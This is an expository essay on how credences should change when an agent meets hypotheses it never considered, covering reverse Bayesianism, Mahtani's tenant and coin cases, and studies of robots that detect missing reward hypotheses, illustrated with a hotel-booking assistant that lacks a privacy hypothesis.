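# How value learners and overseers should update when entirely new hypotheses appear

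## What it means to meet a hypothesis never considered before

Awareness growth happens when a reasoner comes to represent a possibility it did not represent before. For example, a scientist may hear of a newly formulated theory, or a tenant wondering whether the rent will rise may realise that the landlord might sell. It is a topic in Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs on evidence. According to Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, the philosopher Clark Glymour first raised it in 1980 as a difficulty for Bayesian accounts of science, and economists came to discuss it as "unawareness".

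The same difficulty arises in value learning, an AI design in which a machine holds several hypotheses about what a person wants and revises them as it watches the person act. These hypotheses may leave out something the person cares about. When the omission is discovered, both the machine and its overseer have to change their minds, and the standard theory of learning from evidence has no rule for that kind of change.

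### Credences and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. Credences are usually modelled by dividing a total of 1 among a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson distinguishes the set of propositions an agent entertains from the credences the agent assigns to them. Bayesians have argued at length about the credences but have nearly always taken the set of propositions as given.

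Conditionalisation is the standard rule for changing the numbers. When an agent learns E and nothing more, the new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E:

P_E(H) = P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) > 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a procedure for updating on evidence E. The agent sets the credence of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1, and uses the results to recompute the credences in propositions. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew gives the example of a friend, Jan, with starting credences of 3/12 that she is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. On learning that Jan is not a conservative, the agent drops the 7/12 to zero and multiplies the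 other two credences by 12/5, which gives 3/5 and 2/5. The ratio of liberal to centrist stays at 3 to 2, which is reasonable because the news gives no reason to favor either.

In Pettigrew's next case, the person thinking about Jan learns nothing new about her but acquires the concept "leftist". There are now four possibilities instead of three. Conditionalisation cannot be applied, because there is no E to condition on and no old credence in "leftist" to rescale.

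Bayesian conditionalization can never raise an agent's credence in a hypothesis it had not considered. Suppose an agent is certain of "X or Y", and Z is incompatible with both. If Z is among the propositions the agent entertains, the probability axioms require P(Z) = 0. For any evidence E with positive credence, P(Z & E) cannot exceed P(Z), so P(Z | E) is also zero, however well E fits Z. If Z is not among the agent's propositions, P(Z & E) is undefined, and so is P(Z | E). Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule to uncertain evidence doesn't help, because it takes a weighted average of the old conditional credences in Z, which are all zero. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, attribute the failure to the fact that ordinary learning constrains credences over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the space.

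A Bayesian might answer that a perfectly rational agent would have considered every possibility from the start. Aronowitz reports that Glymour foresaw this answer, which he phrased as "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". He objected that it abandons the attempt to explain scientific argument, even at its best. Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set the pattern for modern decision theory, had already conceded something similar. His theory covers an agent who plans over the entire world and chooses once. He thought real people carve out "small worlds" and apply the theory inside them, and he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting these worlds.

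### Unawareness and credence zero

A hypothesis that an agent has never considered is different from one to which it gives credence zero, and the difference shows up in bets, even though conditionalisation cannot give either one positive credence. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, the economist Schipper (2012) quotes a referee who had noticed a "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature that the two are the same.

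Someone with credence 0.3 in a proposition should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. An agent with credence zero in Z has credence 1 in its negation, so it should be willing to pay up to the full $100 for a ticket that wins if Z is false. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) observes that such an agent would bet its entire wealth against Z. But anyone unaware of a proposition is also unaware of its negation, so an agent unaware of Z has no attitude to Z or its negation, and no price for a ticket on either.

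A single choice may not distinguish zero credence from unawareness. Schipper's earlier paper gives an example with three contracts for the sale of a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the suit, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer owes the seller extra compensation if no lawsuit happens. A buyer with credence zero in the lawsuit and a buyer who has never thought of it are both indifferent between contracts 1 and 2. But the buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit prefers contract 2 to contract 3, because he expects to owe the compensation, while the unaware buyer overlooks that clause and is indifferent among all three. No assignment of credences can reproduce that indifference, since a proposition and its negation cannot both have credence zero. Schipper proves the general result for a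 model with several spaces of possibilities, some with a richer vocabulary than others, in which an event that the agent's own space cannot express has no probability, not even zero.

What counts as unawareness depends on the purpose. For decisions, Steele and Stefánsson in *Beyond Uncertainty* count an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could factor it into the choice at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists, who had no idea that their chimneys could warm the planet, were unaware in this sense. So is a person who momentarily forgets to consider health when weighing up careers. This broad definition suits machines well. An assistant may be able to write an essay on privacy and still be unaware of it when booking a hotel, if none of its hypotheses about the guest involves privacy.

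### Refinement and expansion

Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones, or by expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a trip to the cinema. You know that tonight's film is in French or German and that it is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Your awareness grows by refinement if it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language will matter too, since your French and German are poor. Each of the four possibilities then splits into a high-difficulty and a low-difficulty version, which makes eight. Your awareness grows by expansion if you instead realise that the film might be a drama. You then add "French drama" and "German drama" to the original four, which makes six.

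Steele and Stefánsson also have a formal test for distinguishing refinement from expansion. They describe each possibility by the basic propositions true in it, so "French & Thriller" has length two. Both refinement and expansion produce more possibilities, but only refinement makes any of them longer, as when "French & Thriller" becomes "French & Thriller & Low", which has length three.

After a refinement, you can still be certain that the film is a thriller or a comedy, and you could keep all your old credences, though whether you should is a separate question. After an expansion, you have to give up that certainty to give "drama" any credence, so your credences in "thriller" and "comedy" must then sum to less than 1.

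Real cases often combine refinement and expansion. Aronowitz imagines finding pears in the fridge and wondering whether her roommate went shopping. The pears have leaves and no stickers, so they may come from a farm, and her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have paid a surprise visit. The possibility "pears" has split into shop pears and farm pears, and the list of people who might have brought them now includes Nina. De Canson denies that expansion is a separate kind of growth, arguing that a rational agent always keeps a catch-all, a proposition meaning "none of the hypotheses listed so far", which new possibilities then refine.

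### Value learners and the hotel example

A value learner is a system that assigns probabilities to reward hypotheses and updates them as it observes human behaviour. A reward hypothesis is a possible account of what the human values, written as a function that assigns a number to each outcome. According to an entry on the web forum LessWrong, Daniel Dewey suggested this approach in *Learning What to Value* (2011). In his version, the designer supplies a pool of utility functions instead of one, with a probability for each given the agent's interaction history, and the agent maximises expected value over the pool. An overseer is a human who can approve, reject or correct what the system proposes. Deference means proposing an action and abiding by the overseer's decision instead of acting at once. Its best-known formal treatment is the off-switch game, a model of when a machine has reason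 to let a human stop it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a simple example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice but does not know how much she would like it. Her utility could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, so booking has an expected utility of 10. Rob is uncertain only about where Alice's utility falls within a range he has already considered.

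This invented example adapts Russell's hotel case, replacing his scale with named hypotheses so that one can be missing. An assistant is unsure whether Alice cares about price or comfort, and gives each reward hypothesis a credence of 0.5. It knows of one past choice, in which Alice picked an independent hotel over a chain. She would do that with probability 0.6 if "price" is right and 0.4 if "comfort" is right. Conditionalisation multiplies each prior by the probability of her choice under that hypothesis, which gives 0.30 and 0.20, and rescales the results to 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant can book Alice into hotel X, which is worth +10 under "price" and +30 under "comfort". The expected value of booking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, and doing nothing is worth zero, so the assistant should book.

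Then a new hypothesis, "privacy", appears. Alice may care most about who holds her personal data. Hotel X sells its guests' data, so if this hypothesis is true, a booking at X is worth −60.

| Reward hypothesis | Credence before Alice's past choice | Probability of that choice under the hypothesis | Credence after it | Value of booking X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +10 |
| Comfort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +30 |
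| Privacy | none | 0.9 | open | −60 |

Alice has done nothing new. Her one recorded choice fits "privacy" better than it fits either of the assistant's original hypotheses, but it could not count in favour of "privacy" until the assistant had that hypothesis. More choices of the same sort would not have helped. Suppose she had then done something with a probability of only 0.01 under "price" and 0.02 under "comfort". Conditionalisation would have moved the credences to about 0.43 for "price" and 0.57 for "comfort", making the assistant more confident of "comfort" even though neither hypothesis made her behaviour at all likely.

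The assistant's decisions, in the order in which they arise, are these:

1. Whether its list of hypotheses is missing anything. Before "privacy" came to light, the assistant had only Alice's record to go on, and "price" and "comfort" accounted for that record tolerably well.
2. How to redescribe the old possibilities. "Privacy" might be a third rival to "price" and "comfort", which makes this an expansion. Or each of the old hypotheses might split, according to whether Alice also minds what happens to her data.
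3. What to do with the 0.6 and the 0.4. If "privacy" is a rival with any credence of its own, they cannot both stand. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios of old credences unchanged, would keep them at 3 to 2.
4. What credence to give "privacy". If the 3 to 2 ratio holds and "privacy" has credence p, booking X is worth 18(1 − p) − 60p, which turns negative once p passes about 0.23.
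5. How to value outcomes that the old hypotheses never distinguished. The example simply stipulates the −60. A working assistant would have to get the figure from somewhere.
6. Whether to go back over Alice's past choices and learn the reward again, with "privacy" among the candidates.
7. Whether to book, to drop the plan or to defer to Alice, who may never have wondered what hotel X does with her data.

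## Noticing that a hypothesis is missing

Conditionalisation only compares the hypotheses already on a list, so the hotel assistant needs some other sign that one is missing. It might observe something that its hypotheses rule out, find that they all predict Alice's behaviour badly, or hear from somebody that it has left something out.

### Observations that no hypothesis allows

The clearest sign that a hypothesis is missing is an event to which every current hypothesis gave probability zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies an agent who is unsure how the world works and spreads her credence over causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine the values of some from the values of others. In each period the agent sets some variables, observes some of the results and conditionalises on them. If every model she believes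 in gave those results probability zero, they rule out all of her models, and she has no positive credences left to rescale.

Halpern and colleagues solve this with a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Karl Popper in the 1930s. Instead of one assignment of credences, the agent has one for every non-empty set of models. The assignment μ_F gives her credences on learning that the true model is in the set F, so μ_F(F) = 1. The assignments must also fit together. If F″ is part of F′ and F′ is part of F, then

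μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′).

When μ_F(F′) is positive, this is ordinary conditionalisation. When it is zero, both sides are zero for any μ_F′, so the equation does not constrain μ_F′ and the system supplies it directly.

In their first example, a governor in British India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt cobras, which lowers the population from 1 to 0. In the true model, people also breed cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the population rises to 2. Each unit of population lowers utility by 2, and the bounty lowers it by 1. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces it and gets −5. Because his model gave this outcome probability zero, he switches to the credences his system holds for such a case, which assign probability 1 to the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

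He recovers so quickly because the example supplies the right answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest that he could be seen as unaware of snake breeding, but in the formal model his system includes the true account from the start, with credence zero. They treat the credences he adopts after an "impossible" event as the analyst's description of how he would react, and he need not foresee that reaction himself. A machine built this way could only switch to models that its designer had already included. If nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, an impossible observation shows that the list of hypotheses is wrong but not what to add to it.

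### Steady states

Whether an agent ever makes such an observation depends on what it does. In Halpern and colleagues' second example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because they are convinced the sun would not rise otherwise. They value a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9 and expect a day with neither to be worth 0, so they never skip the ritual. The sun rises after the ritual in both their model and the true one, so they never see evidence against their belief, although skipping the ritual once would refute it.

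Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, when the agent's action is the best one given her beliefs and its observed results leave those beliefs unchanged. The governor avoided it only because the two models happened to predict different results for the action he preferred.

A value learner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the assistant only shows Alice hotels that sell their guests' data. Her choices among them would depend on price and comfort even if she cared a lot about privacy. The assistant would predict her choices well, and further bookings would give it no reason to doubt its list of hypotheses.

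Halpern and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, an agent whose system includes the true model always settles into a steady state, though possibly one with false beliefs. With randomness, she may never settle. In their third example, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left. In one of her models, right wins 75% of the time and left wins 50%. In the other, right wins 50% of the time and left wins 75%. In fact, both win 50% of the time. Wins and losses are possible under either model, so she never sees a result that her models can't explain.

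Suppose she keeps choosing right. Each win multiplies the odds on the first model by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A win and a loss together multiply them by 0.75, so after ten of each, odds that began even have fallen to about 0.06 to 1. She switches to left, where the same thing happens in reverse, and she keeps switching forever. A designer could see from the whole record, though not from any single result, that her confidence keeps reversing and that the action she expects to win three times in four wins only half the time.

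### Agents who know their models are incomplete

All these agents are certain that the truth lies among the models they currently believe in, even if they have been wrong before. Halpern and colleagues also describe an "introspectively unaware" agent, who suspects that she is missing something but cannot say what. She has a credence ξ(a) that action a will produce something inexplicable, and an estimate v* of what her prospects would be worth after such a discovery. She values the action at

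ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a according to her current models).

The second part includes later payoffs, discounted for delay, and she revises ξ as evidence comes in.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the value of exploring for the tribe. Suppose a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 of the same reward today. Performing the ritual every day is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Under the tribe's current model, skipping it once and then always performing it is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so an agent who is sure of that model never skips. But suppose the tribe thinks skipping has a 0.2 chance of leading to a surprise, while performing the ritual has none. Skipping is then worth 0.2v* + 0.8 × 81, which is more than 90 if v* is above 126. If a day with the ritual were worth only 3, v* would only need to be above 42.

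So this agent explores mainly when her known options are poor, as Halpern and colleagues point out. This is a problem for value learning, because an assistant whose bookings seem to go well has the least reason to look for what it is missing. The model also takes ξ and v* as given. Choosing ξ amounts to deciding how much credence to reserve for the unknown, and the model doesn't determine that amount. Exploring also carries risks when the subject is a person. The assistant could find out whether Alice minds hotel X by booking it, but asking her would be less risky.

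### Behaviour that every reward hypothesis fits badly

When the evidence is human behaviour, observations are rarely strictly impossible, because most value learners allow for mistakes and so give every choice some probability under every reward hypothesis. They usually assume the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β represents the person's "rationality". At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best one more reliably.

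Designers usually fix β in advance. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot infer it. If a person wants something that none of the robot's hypotheses includes, her behaviour will look inefficient under all of them, and the inferred β will be low. In their leading example, a woman pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her body, but the robot has no hypothesis about distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's height, and a standard learner infers that she wants the arm closer to the table.

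Their robot compares her push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If E is the effort of the actual push (its squared size), E* is the effort of the gentlest one, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, the estimate is

β = k / (2(E − E*)).

With k = 7, efforts of 10 and 9.5 give β = 7, while efforts of 10 and 3 give β = 0.5. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down, so a mostly sideways push gives a low β, and the robot learns little or nothing from it.

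The researchers calibrated the test on 12 people. They told each person which feature to correct, so the researchers knew when the robot lacked that feature. Inferred rationality was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. In a second study with 12 participants, a robot using the test made significantly smaller errors than a standard learner when it lacked the relevant feature, and did no worse when it had the feature. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot as better at understanding the task, which is unsurprising because the test keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing but does not supply the missing feature.

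In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the test to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot now assigns joint credences to reward hypotheses and values of β, and raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every hypothesis. When 12 people demonstrated keeping a cup away from a laptop, a goal included in the robot's hypotheses, it identified the right hypothesis with high β. They also demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which its hypotheses did not include, and β was low for every hypothesis.

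Two other cases went less well. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. In the second, the robot knew the relevant feature, closeness to the table, but people found it hard to demonstrate. The best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy. More demonstrations eventually fixed this. The first error may be harder to avoid, because Bobu and colleagues expect it to become more common as robots consider more hypotheses, since a wrong one is then more likely to fit.

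### A careless guest or a missing hypothesis

A low β can also mean that the person is careless. Suppose the hotel assistant had ten more of Alice's bookings. In each she chose between hotel A and hotel B, and A was better by one unit of reward under both "price" and "comfort". She took A five times and B five times. Suppose also that in every booking exactly one of the two hotels sold its guests' data, and she always took the other one.

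| Account of the ten bookings | β | Probability of the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| "Price" or "comfort", and Alice chooses carefully | 2 | 0.00001 |
| "Price" or "comfort", and Alice chooses at random | 0 | 0.001 |
| "Privacy" (also one unit of reward), and Alice chooses carefully | 2 | 0.28 |

The assistant can calculate only the first two rows because it lacks the "privacy" hypothesis. Random choice fits about 77 times better than careful choice, so the inferred β drops to zero under both "price" and "comfort", and the assistant raises a flag. "Privacy" fits nearly 290 times better than random choice, but with only the other two hypotheses, the assistant cannot tell a guest who clicks at random from one who consistently protects her data.

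The assistant could look for a pattern in the misfits. Suppose it records each hotel's data policy, although none of its hypotheses uses that information. If Alice were clicking at random, her five choices of B would exactly match a given five-five split of the bookings, such as one based on data policy, only once in 252 times. But if the assistant searched through 200 unrelated splits, it would have a better than even chance of finding a match by accident. It should therefore test any pattern it finds on new bookings, because random clicks would match the pattern on ten more bookings only once in 1,024 times.

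Even a lasting pattern may not reflect something Alice values. Perhaps the hotel she picked was always first on the screen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So Alice's choices fit equally well with a guest who likes saving money and chooses well and one who hates saving money and reliably picks what she likes least.

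Preferring simple explanations does not help, because the account with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one. Even complete knowledge of how Alice would behave in every situation would not show which account is right, because the learner also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and it cannot get that from behaviour alone. Bobu and colleagues could calibrate their test because they had told people what to aim for, but nobody can set what Alice actually wants in this way.

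Later work avoids part of this problem by having the robot ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot infers a separate rationality for each feature. If people attend to a feature, its value should vary little between demonstrations. If it varies a lot, they may be indifferent to it or may have been concentrating on something else, and the demonstrations cannot show which. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

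In a study with 12 people, these new demonstrations improved the learned reward, while demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse. Much of the gain came from giving the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The method also looks only for features that people taught badly. It chooses them from a list that the designers provide and a language model narrows down, so it would find "privacy" only if the designers had already listed it.

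### Hearing it from someone else

More observation will not reveal every gap. The tribe could watch sunrises forever without noticing what it had missed, and a robot that sees only paths avoiding both a person and a laptop cannot tell which one matters. A learner may also lack the concept it needs. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a farmer puzzled by deformed crops, who would be unlikely to discover fungus by planting more crops and hears about it from a neighbour.

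The learner has to be able to recognise evidence that a hypothesis is missing. That evidence may come as an order from a person, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can miss it. A robot that always takes the best action under its estimate of someone's preferences will never follow an order for an action that isn't best under any of the preferences it considers. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features that the robot knows. Unless the weights on the features cancel out, one of the two extreme actions is always best. An order for the middle action must then reflect something other than those two features, but the robot treats it as a mistake.

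Milli and colleagues give a test for a missing hypothesis. Their robot adopts whichever preferences make the orders it has received most probable. They prove that such a robot should follow a person's first order if some preferences on its list make that order best. If it refuses the first order, the preferences on its list probably leave out a feature that matters to the person.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that after raising a flag, the robot could stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on. Discarding the input stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson. But if the person was trying to tell it about a concern missing from its hypotheses, the robot loses its best chance of finding out.

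People can also report only what they have noticed. In the study by Merker and colleagues, participants who watched the robot attempt the task without being told what it was unsure about often misidentified the feature it had got wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who overlooks a vulnerability in code. Different reward functions can then imply the same feedback, so a learner cannot distinguish them using that feedback alone. If Alice does not know that hotel X sells its guests' data, she will not object to it, so the assistant may have to mention it first.

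### Setting the alarm

A designer can make missing hypotheses easier to find by varying what the system offers. If Alice sometimes sees hotels with the same price and comfort but different data policies, her choices can reveal a concern she would otherwise have had no chance to show. An overseer can look for credences that keep reversing and for first instructions that the system overrules. It also helps to ask an open question, such as whether anything else matters, because people can't raise an unlisted concern by choosing between listed options.

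The designer also has to decide how much misfit should trigger an alarm. Suppose a guest makes ten bookings like Alice's, with β = 2, but A sells data in only three of them and B in the other seven. The alarm goes off when the guest has chosen B a certain number of times.

| Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm, if the guest cares only about price or comfort | Chance of catching a guest who cares about privacy |
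|---|---|---|
| 3 choices of B | 11% | 85% |
| 5 choices of B | 0.4% | 15% |

The better setting depends on what the system does after an alarm. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot discarded what it had learned about any feature it flagged, then asked people to choose between pairs of movements. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13% on average after five questions. But when the robot wrongly flagged a feature that people had taught well, it lost good information and did worse until people's answers replaced what it had lost.

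If the hotel assistant responds to an alarm by dropping the booking, a false alarm loses the expected 18 and a miss loses 60, which gives the same threshold of 0.23 as before. If the assistant can instead get a reliable answer from Alice using 2 units of her time, asking is better than booking whenever the chance of losing 60 is above 1 in 30. The assistant cannot do this calculation because the −60 comes from the hypothesis it lacks, so its designer has to set the alarm in advance by guessing how badly a booking could go.

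## Redescribing the old possibilities

Once the hotel assistant has the hypothesis "privacy", it has to work out how that hypothesis relates to "price" and "comfort". If "comfort" meant soft beds and quiet rooms, a guest who protects her data is a new kind of guest. If it was a label for every guest who looks beyond price, it already included her. Which of the old credences should fall depends on which meaning "comfort" had, and the assistant can't determine that from the values 0.6 and 0.4.

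### The Other Tenant

Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) uses two short stories to show how much can depend on this. In The Other Tenant, you are the guest of Bob, who rents a room in a flat he shares with his landlord. In the morning you hear singing from the shower. You think it must be the landlord or Bob, and give each a credence of 0.5. Your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5, since Bob is the only tenant you have in mind. Then it occurs to you that a second tenant may live there and may be the singer.

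Mahtani does not fix a credence for the new possibility. If it gets 0.2, the natural result is this:

| Who is singing | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | none | 0.2 |
| A tenant, whether Bob or another | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The landlord and Bob both lose some credence, and "tenant" gains on "landlord" because there may now be two tenants.

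Reverse Bayesianism rules this out if it applies to every pair of old propositions. "Landlord" and "tenant" began with equal credences and together still cover all the possibilities, so both have to stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" also began equal, so "Bob" has to stay at 0.5 too, which leaves no credence for the other tenant. A defender could first give the other tenant a credence of zero and then raise it, but Mahtani points out that this second step could not be conditionalisation.

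A weaker version of the rule, from Steele and Stefánsson, does better here. It keeps the ratio of two old propositions only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between them. The new possibility is irrelevant if both propositions are incompatible with it, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. "Landlord" and "Bob" are both incompatible with another tenant's being the singer, so they stay equal. The rule doesn't require "landlord" and "tenant" to stay equal, because if another tenant is singing, "tenant" is true and "landlord" is false. It therefore allows any credences of the form 0.5 − k for the landlord, 0.5 − k for Bob and 2k for the other tenant. The table uses k = 0.1.

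### The Other Tails

In Mahtani's second story, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in the lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. If that possibility also gets 0.2, your credences should change like this:

| How the coin lands | Credence before | Credence after |
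|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, showing a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, showing Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Tails, whatever it shows | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin is still fair, so only the probability of "lion" should fall. But the weaker rule treats "heads" and "lion" as it treated "landlord" and "Bob", keeping them equal, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Tails then comes out at 0.6, even though engraving different pictures on that side doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails.

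The two stories have the same form. If you replace "landlord" with "heads", "tenant" with "tails", "Bob" with "lion" and "another tenant" with "Stonehenge", every credence and logical relation in the first story carries over to the second. But in the flat story the narrower pair, "landlord" and "Bob", should keep its ratio, while in the coin story the broader pair, "heads" and "tails", should. A rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations will give the same answer in both stories, so it must get at least one wrong. This argument is strong because it applies however the rule is worded.

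### What the credences leave out

Mahtani's own explanation is that you already had attitudes towards the possibilities you had not thought of. She extends the story of the flat so that you run the kitchen tap, which disturbs the shower, and the singer shouts to the landlord, "Bob and I are your tenants". You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if you have stayed many times with these close friends in their small, familiar flat. You had not thought of a second tenant in either version. Mahtani argues that only a difference in your earlier attitudes can explain the difference in surprise. She calls these attitudes dispositional, meaning they consist in, or cause, tendencies to react or bet in certain ways, even if you never consciously think about the proposition.

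She leaves open whether such an attitude is a credence. If it is, you were never fully unaware of the other tenant, and conditionalisation can explain the change whenever evidence prompts the new thought. An odd tone in the singing could favour "tenant" over "landlord", whereas seeing a Stonehenge coin would not favour tails over heads. Comparing credences before and after will not always separate the effect of ordinary updating from that of wider awareness. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that the later credences can reflect both, even in someone who follows reverse Bayesianism.

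Mahtani admits this is only a sketch. It does not explain how credences should move when a possibility occurs to you with no new evidence. She also sets aside radically new concepts, which people may have no prior attitude to.

A variation on her story suggests that the reasons behind the old credences matter too. Suppose the landlord has the shower every other morning, the tenants have it on the remaining mornings, and you have lost track of whose morning it is. You again give the landlord 0.5 and Bob 0.5. If you then think of the possibility of a second tenant, the landlord should stay at 0.5 and only Bob should lose credence, as with the coin. You may be just as ready to believe in a second tenant as you were in the original story, but your reason for giving the landlord 0.5 has changed.

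Mahtani could count this as another disposition, since you would be disposed to keep the landlord at 0.5 if you heard of a second tenant. For a designer, though, reasons are easier to inspect than dispositions. The hotel assistant consists of two reward hypotheses and two numbers, so questioning it would not reveal a hidden attitude to privacy. But its designer may have kept a record of how they chose the numbers.

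### Whether the old propositions survive

Reverse Bayesianism can preserve the ratio of two credences only if both propositions still exist after awareness grows. A defender of the rule might say that the "tenant" proposition does not, because "tenant" at first referred only to Bob and now covers somebody else. It would then be a different proposition, and its credence could change freely.

Mahtani warns that this defence is easy to overuse. If every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions with new ones, there would be no pair left to compare, so any change of credence would comply with the rule. Steele and Stefánsson discuss the same defence against other counterexamples and find it ad hoc. They argue that a model of someone's own perspective should normally treat a proposition as the same if that person does.

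So at least some propositions have to survive, and someone has to decide which. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) makes this decision a separate stage. During awareness revision, the agent works out which propositions there are now and which of them correspond to old ones. The agent sets its credences only afterwards, during belief extension, when a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can use those matches.

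This is enough to distinguish Mahtani's cases. Before the new thought, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were the same possibility to you. In the flat case, you match that possibility to "Bob", so "landlord" and "Bob" keep their ratio. In the coin case, you match the old possibility of tails to "tails, whatever it shows", so "heads" and "tails" keep their ratio. So the ratio rule gives the right answer in both cases.

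Roussos's *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020) presents an earlier version of the idea and shows how the matching works mathematically. Each old proposition maps to one new proposition, and the mapping preserves "and" and "or" but not "not". In one example, you expect rain or shine, with a credence of 0.5 in each, and then hear a forecast that gives a hurricane a probability of 0.3. "Rain" maps to "rain" and "shine" to "shine". "Not rain" used to mean the same as "shine", but now it also includes the hurricane. Your old credences become conditional on "rain or shine", so rain and shine each get half of the remaining 0.7, which is 0.35, and "not rain" rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

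In a second example, you realise that rain and shine could each be warm or cold, and the forecast gives warm weather a probability of 0.6. Your credences in rain and shine both stay at 0.5. But "rainy and warm" could have any credence from 0.1 to 0.5, because you don't yet know how temperature and rain are related. So matching the old propositions correctly does not always determine the new credences.

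Steele and Stefánsson reject another kind of two-stage account, in which credences first change by reverse Bayesianism and then shift again. They regard the second shift as odd, spontaneous learning that would be hard to justify. Roussos's first stage changes no credences, so this objection does not apply to it.

It is harder to say how the agent should choose the matches. Roussos proposes choosing conservatively, by preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the discovery has not disturbed. This seems to work well for the coin, because Stonehenge gives you reason to doubt that all tails sides show lions, but not that a coin lands heads or tails. In the flat, you also have no reason to doubt that the singer is the landlord or a tenant, but keeping the two at even odds gives the wrong answer. To choose correctly, you seem to need to know why the odds were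 even, which was because of the number of known residents in the flat and because the coin was fair in the other case. Roussos describes the proposal as partial and spells it out only for a special case.

### Replacing the whole space

Steele and Stefánsson formally model what changes in these cases. They start from basic propositions, which state simple facts without words like "and" or "not". A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition, and the agent discards any assignments she regards as inconsistent.

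In the flat example, the model starts with three basic propositions, "landlord", "Bob" and "tenant". You accept two of the eight ways to assign them truth values, one in which only "landlord" is true and one in which "Bob" and "tenant" are both true. When you think of the other tenant, you add a fourth basic proposition, "another tenant", which makes sixteen assignments, and you accept three of them. All three give a truth value to "another tenant", which neither of the original two did, so strictly speaking the old and new spaces have no possibility in common.

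The propositions can still survive. Steele and Stefánsson treat a proposition as a function that gives a set of possibilities for each state of awareness. "Bob" gives one possibility before the change and one after, while "Tenant" gives one before and two after, so the two propositions were interchangeable only before the change.

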